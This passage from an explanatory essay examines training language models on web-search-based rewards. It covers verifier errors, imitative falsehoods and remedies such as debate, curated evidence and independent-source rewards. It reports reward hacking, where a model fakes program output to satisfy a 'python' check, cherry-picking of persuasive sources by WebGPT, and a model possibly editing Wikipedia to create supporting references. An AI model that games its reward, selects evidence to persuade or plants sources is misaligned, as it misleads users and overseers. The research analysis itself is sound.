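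SOAR also answered more questions correctly. Across seven test sets, its 3-billion-parameter model got 41.4% right, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1. The main tests used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018 instead of the live web, so the model did not have to deal with unreliable or planted pages.

### A comparison from 2026

A later test by other researchers did not show the large advantage that Chen, Asai and colleagues found for the binary reward. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each reward and compared the results with those from their own method. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a model can't score well by saying very little.

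| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Luo and colleagues' method, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The results for the two rewards are within one point of each other for every model. Both rewards improved Llama considerably but made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B, which had improved greatly in the earlier study. The studies used different training questions and measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

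Their method uses search results to label the model's reasoning instead of scoring its final answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each step the model writes before answering, and the step gets a label such as "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to leave out or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer, and can later do so without a search. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. A second stage of training, in which a stronger model corrected the two smaller Qwen models, raised their scores to 66.1 and 70.6.

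Unlike a single reward for the whole answer, this approach shows the model which parts of its reasoning lacked support. It still has trouble with missing evidence, because VeriScore treats a claim as unsupported when the search finds nothing about it. The model can therefore learn to label a true but obscure fact as unreliable.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's WebGPT paper describes the labelling procedure in detail and links to the full instructions for contractors. Meta's researchers released their training code, questions and faster version of VeriScore. These publications describe research models and do not show whether the companies train their public products the same way.

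Google's statement about the training of AI Mode, quoted earlier, does concern a public product. The phrase "backed up by inputs" seems to describe a reward for supported statements more than one that only penalises contradictions. The statement leaves unclear whether the inputs include live search results, and how a true statement that they do not cover is scored.

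## Whether retrieved sources are reliable enough to train on

Rewarding a model based on search results trains it to make claims that web pages support. If it is rewarded for agreeing with false pages, it may learn their errors and repeat them whenever the subject comes up.

The case for training on retrieved evidence despite this risk has four premises:

1. Support is easier to judge than truth.
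2. Retrieved pages are mostly right.
3. Their remaining errors are scattered, not systematic.
4. The model does not choose evidence for its power to persuade.

### How well the premises hold

Whether a source supports a claim is easier to judge than whether the claim is true, which is why OpenAI asked WebGPT's contractors to judge support. A verifier can judge support perfectly and still reward the wrong year for the bridge, because the travel blog does contain 1913. But training will push the model towards the truth if the reward is higher on average for true claims than for false ones, and that depends on how reliable the retrieved pages are.

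The audits described earlier found that chat assistants cited few sites known to be unreliable, which gives some reason to think that most retrieved pages are right. But the audits mostly rated sites rather than individual claims, and many sites had no rating. Developers also have the most to gain from training on questions the model answers wrongly, and good pages are probably scarcer for these. They can choose well-documented questions instead, or let the verifier search only a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. Most retrieved pages are then right, but only because the training skips the harder subjects.

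Misprints, swapped digits and out-of-date figures are scattered across the web, and an error about one bridge usually has no connection with an error about another. But thousands of pages may repeat the same misconception, and planted pages also cluster on subjects that few other people write about. Those subjects probably account for a small share of all questions, but a model that learns the truth about most subjects can still learn a falsehood about one of them.

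Methods differ in how much the model chooses its own evidence. WebGPT picked the quotations that the contractors saw, whereas VeriScore runs its own searches, so the model it scores cannot choose which pages are used to check its claims. The model's wording can still affect the results, because a search for "the bridge opened in 1913" is more likely to find a blog that gives that date than a search for "when did the bridge open?" is. Searching with neutral questions would largely avoid this problem.

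### What wrong evidence does to the reward

Suppose a verifier gives a claim a reward of 1 if it finds support and 0 if it does not. Let e be the share of false claims that it scores as supported, and d the share of true claims that it scores as unsupported. Both shares include errors on the pages as well as the verifier's own misreadings. A true claim then earns 1 − d on average and a false claim earns e, so truth earns more than falsehood by

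(1 − d) − e = 1 − d − e

This gap is positive whenever a true claim is more likely than a false one to be judged "supported". The verdict's likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for sources, is then (1 − d) / e, which is above 1.

Scattered errors shrink the gap without changing its direction. With e and d both at 0.1, the gap is 0.8. If both rise to 0.4, the gap falls to 0.2, and training still favours the truth, but more weakly. Concentrated errors can reverse the gap, as in these invented figures.

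| Claims | Share of all claims | e | d | A true claim earns | A false claim earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subjects | 95% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Subjects with a popular misconception | 5% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| All claims together | 100% | 0.13 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.745 |

If both groups contain the same mix of true and false claims, the average gap is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−0.3), or 0.745. A developer who tested the verifier on a random sample would see that figure, which is close to 0.8, and might conclude that the reward works well. But on the subjects with a misconception, training would make false answers more probable, and the rewards would rise as if the model were improving.

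Nakano and colleagues use the term imitative falsehood for a false statement that the training objective rewards, however much data and computing power the developer uses. Most hallucinations, by contrast, occur because the model fails to achieve its objective. For example, GPT-3 learned to imitate human writing, and with one set of instructions it answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself, and that people might be angry with you for doing it on purpose. Rewarding a model for supporting its answers with sources can remove some imitative falsehoods, but it creates new ones on subjects where support is easier to find for false claims than for true ones. Whether retrieved pages are reliable enough to train on therefore depends on the subject, and can't be judged from an average over all subjects.

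### Experiments with random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how this gap, which the paper calls J, affects reinforcement learning. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question. In a simplified version of training, p changes over time at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is a positive number that sets the speed of training, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes wrongly, every part of the formula except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. A smaller positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result. If p is exactly 1, the model never answers correctly, so the rate is zero because there are no right answers to reinforce.

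Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with about 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and randomly changing some of its rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the formula predicts.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also used programming tasks, and recorded the best average score each run reached on tests of the programs. The best score was 0.892 when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 5% of correct ones, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50%, the verifier accepts wrong programs as often as correct ones, so the last score probably reflects what the model could already do, or what it learned from a separate penalty for badly formatted answers. All the runs shared one random seed, and some runs with more verifier errors scored slightly higher than the run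 with the fewest, so small differences mean little.

These results are reassuring about random errors in sources, such as misprints, but much less so about misconceptions, which can be predictable. The researchers changed rewards at random, and a model cannot learn to exploit an error it cannot predict.

### Experiments with predictable errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors in a verifier with predictable ones. They trained two models, with about 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific faults into the verifier.

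| Fault in the verifier | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changes some rewards at random | Slower learning, but a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, but a similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
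| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Rewarding the word "Certainly" did limited harm, because a model can easily begin an answer with it and still do the sum properly. But to include "python", the model began writing something that looked like a computer program and made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −033.054 instead of 79.637. Training then reinforced this behaviour in place of real arithmetic.

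The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much training would damage accuracy. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because training made the exploitable ones more common. It could also collapse when the verifier accepted wrong answers only above or only below the correct number. Accepting them on both sides meant more verifier errors but only stopped the improvement early.

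A popular misconception is more like these predictable faults than a random one, because the model can repeat it whenever the subject comes up and will probably be rewarded. This is only an analogy, since a sum has an exact answer and the researchers designed the faults. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on verifier errors, similarly concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. It describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin outside them. It also mentions a far more accurate verifier that improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, so accuracy on a fixed test is a poor basis for choosing a verifier.

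### Experiments with search

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) examines training a model with a search tool that lacks the necessary evidence. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the model searched had no page with the answer to 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Models trained with this copy later scored 2 to 6 points lower on the same test than models trained with a repaired copy.

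The model seems to have earned rewards on 866 of the questions by guessing correctly from memory, as in the Louisiana Purchase example from Huang and colleagues. However, missing pages are a less serious problem than false pages, because the researchers still scored the answers against a correct key.

*EchoSpec* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning makes search models more likely to accept a claim because several passages repeat it, and less likely to decline to answer when the evidence is inadequate. The paper attributes both effects to the reward. In ordinary question sets, a repeated claim is usually correct, so the model never has to distinguish repetition from evidence. It gets the same reward for stopping at the first passage with an answer as for checking further. A wrong guess and a refusal both get no reward, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Training on clean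 evidence can therefore leave a model more vulnerable to poor evidence later.

None of these experiments directly tests training on unreliable web sources. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, score one against ordinary search results and the other against expert-checked answers, and compare them on subjects where the web is often wrong. Without such a test, the calculation above shows that a model can learn falsehoods from a reward, but not how often this happens with existing rewards.

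### Choosing evidence to persuade

Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gave WebGPT an incentive to cherry-pick sources that the contractors would find convincing, even if other evidence contradicted them. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI predicts more broadly that citations will eventually not be enough to evaluate accuracy.

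Some invented numbers show why selection matters. Suppose a random page on a subject supports the true answer half the time and a particular false answer 5% of the time. Support from a random page then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, which is good evidence. Now let the model read 20 such pages and quote whichever one suits its answer. If the pages are independent, it will almost certainly find support for the true answer, but it will also find support for the false one with a probability of

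1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The ratio falls to about 1.6, even though the pages are the same. A contractor who sees only the chosen quotation cannot tell whether it came from a typical page or from the one exception among 20.

As a remedy, Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models look for evidence, one for a claim and the other against it, and a judge decides which has made the better case. In the bridge example, a model arguing for 1913 could quote the blog and the page that copied it. Its opponent would be rewarded for persuading the judge otherwise, giving it a reason to produce the archive and point out that the page copied the blog.

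Debate works only if there is contrary evidence to find and the judge can recognise its value. If nearly every page repeats a misconception, the side arguing for the truth has little to quote. The judge may also prefer the more fluent argument. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a possible next step but did not test whether it would reduce cherry-picking in WebGPT.

### When model-written pages return as evidence

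A model's mistake can later become evidence for the same mistake. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a blogger that a bridge opened in 1913, and the blogger publishes the answer on a page that a search engine then indexes. When developers train the next model, a verifier that checks claims against search results finds the page and rewards the wrong date. The new model then produces the error more often, and more people publish it.

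Each new page raises e, the share of false claims that find support. If e exceeds 1 − d, where d is the share of true claims that no page supports, false claims find support more often than true ones. On a well-covered subject with d at 0.1, e would have to pass 0.9, but on an obscure subject, where d might be 0.6, it would only have to pass 0.4. This loop is therefore most dangerous on subjects with few good pages, which are also the easiest to influence with planted pages.

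A model could also create evidence deliberately. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference. Reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior once the model had found it by chance, even if no human had demonstrated it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. Models that can post text or edit pages do not have that limitation.

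Developers can break the loop by scoring answers against an old copy of the web. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia predates today's chatbots, so it contains almost none of their mistakes. But it also lacks everything people have learned or corrected since, and the experiment with missing evidence showed that such gaps also cause problems.

### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

If some verdicts are less trustworthy than others, a developer can let them affect training less. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, do this by testing how much each verdict depends on its evidence. A verifier gives every atomic claim in the model's reasoning a score from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). The program then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and has the verifier score it again. If Δ is the size of the change, the verdict's weight is

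w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

where exp is the exponential function and 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. A verdict that hardly changes when its best evidence disappears probably rests on something else, such as how plausible the claim sounds.

This measure detects unreliable verdicts but can't detect unreliable sources. Suppose the verifier scores the false claim "the bridge opened in 1913" at 0.9 when it can read the blog's sentence and at −0.4 when it cannot. Because the verdict depends entirely on the blog, the score changes by 1.3. That gives a weight above 0.99, so the claim gets almost the full reward.

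Xie and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on questions that came with Wikipedia passages. One, a Qwen model, truthfully answered 45.4% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 42.6% after training that rewarded only the format and the final answer. Removing the weights lowered its average over four tests of factual accuracy from 25.4 to 24.4. The weighting therefore seems to help a little, but with misreadings of decent evidence rather than with poor sources. The same training also raised the model's score on a mathematics test by about 10 points compared with the simpler reward. Better fact-checking does not obviously explain that, so some other difference in the training may have contributed to both gains.

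*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) instead estimates the verifier's error rate and corrects for it. In its mathematics experiments, a language model re-examines answers that a simple checker has rejected, to see how many were right. For web evidence, a single estimate would have the same weakness as the average gap, because correcting for an e of 0.13 would not fix the subjects where e is 0.7.

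### Rewarding independent sources

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built a reward that checks whether sources are independent and whether the answer deals with conflicts between them. In their method, called CSEG, a language model puts the answer through up to six checks and labels it by the first one it fails.

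| Label | What the label means | Reward, (label − 1) / 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no relevant citation | 0 |
| 2 | Only one cited source supports it | 0.17 |
| 3 | Several sources support it, but they share one origin | 0.33 |
| 4 | The sources conflict, and the answer does not notice | 0.50 |
| 5 | The answer overstates an agreement, or does not say which source holds which view | 0.67 |
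| 6 | The answer weighs conflicting sources badly | 0.83 |
| 7 | The answer passes every check that applies | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the sources for the main claim shared one origin, and another 12.5% missed conflicting evidence. A training reward based only on whether the final answer was correct would have given all of these flawed answers full credit.

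The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model, which labeled 83.9% of test answers correctly. They used it to train a larger model that wrote answers from a fixed set of search results. According to a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with a label of 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Only 9.8% passed every check, up from 4.9%.

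This is the most direct evidence that training can improve how a model handles copied and conflicting pages, but it does not show that the answers became more accurate. Zhao and colleagues state that the method measures how an answer relates to the retrieved pages, not whether it is true, and that developers should also check the answer itself.

The bridge example shows why. An answer that gives the false date, 1913, and cites the blog and its copy gets a label of 3, because two pages support it but share one origin. An answer that gives the correct date, 1931, can cite only the archive, so under the rules as written it gets a label of 2 and half the reward. This happens because of the order of the checks, which a developer could change, for example by giving a source and its copies the same reward as one source alone. Even then, the reward would favour well-covered subjects over those with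 a single authoritative record.

### Using curated evidence

Another remedy is to replace open web search with a collection that experts have assembled. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated political claims on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the predictions with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight.

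Without search, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited a page. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised scores by 233% on average. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a best score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

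Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which makes the improvement less impressive. The correct article was among the top three results for 96% of claims, so a model could often score well by copying the rating from the matching summary. The study shows that models can use the right evidence when they have it, but little about how well they would reason from evidence without a verdict. It also tested models while they were answering, not during training.

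Even a small collection of curated evidence could still be useful in training. Suppose that, for subjects with a popular misconception, a trusted collection reduces e from 0.7 to 0.1 but raises d to 0.8 because it omits most true claims. The gap changes from −0.3 to 0.1, so the reward slightly favors true claims. However, the model also learns to leave out the true claims missing from the collection, unless the verifier treats missing evidence differently from contradiction.

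Someone also has to choose what goes into the collection. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by GPT-4o's search versions were mostly credible but leaned left. They could not tell whether the models, the search tools or the available sources were responsible. Nakano and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree with their rules for rating sources. Choices about which sources to train on affect every later answer, and users cannot see those choices as they can see a list of citations.

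### Withholding the reward

When the evidence on a subject is too weak, a developer can leave that subject out of the reward. In the example with 95% ordinary claims, dropping the other 5% changes the gap on those subjects from −0.3 to 0. Training then no longer teaches the misconception, but it doesn't correct one the model already has.

Some evidence suggests that this works when pages are missing. After *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* removed the questions whose evidence was absent from the old copy of Wikipedia, the Search-R1 method scored 45.81 with that copy and 46.09 with the repaired one, so almost all of the old copy's disadvantage had disappeared. The Baidu researchers' method from the previous section also ignores claims for which Wikipedia has too little information, but they did not set out to test it on unreliable sources.

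False evidence is hard to exclude because it looks like any other evidence. Pages that contradict each other, or many pages that draw on one source, are useful warning signs, but a misconception that nobody has corrected online produces no contradictions and has no obvious common source.

A developer could instead measure the gap for each subject, using claims that experts have checked without relying on the same search results. With 50 true and 50 false claims on a subject where e is 0.7 and d is 0.6, the estimated gap would typically be off by about 0.1, which is accurate enough to distinguish −0.3 from zero. The developer would still have to decide how broadly to define each subject, because a test of "health" as a whole could miss one popular myth about vaccines among thousands of sound claims about common illnesses.
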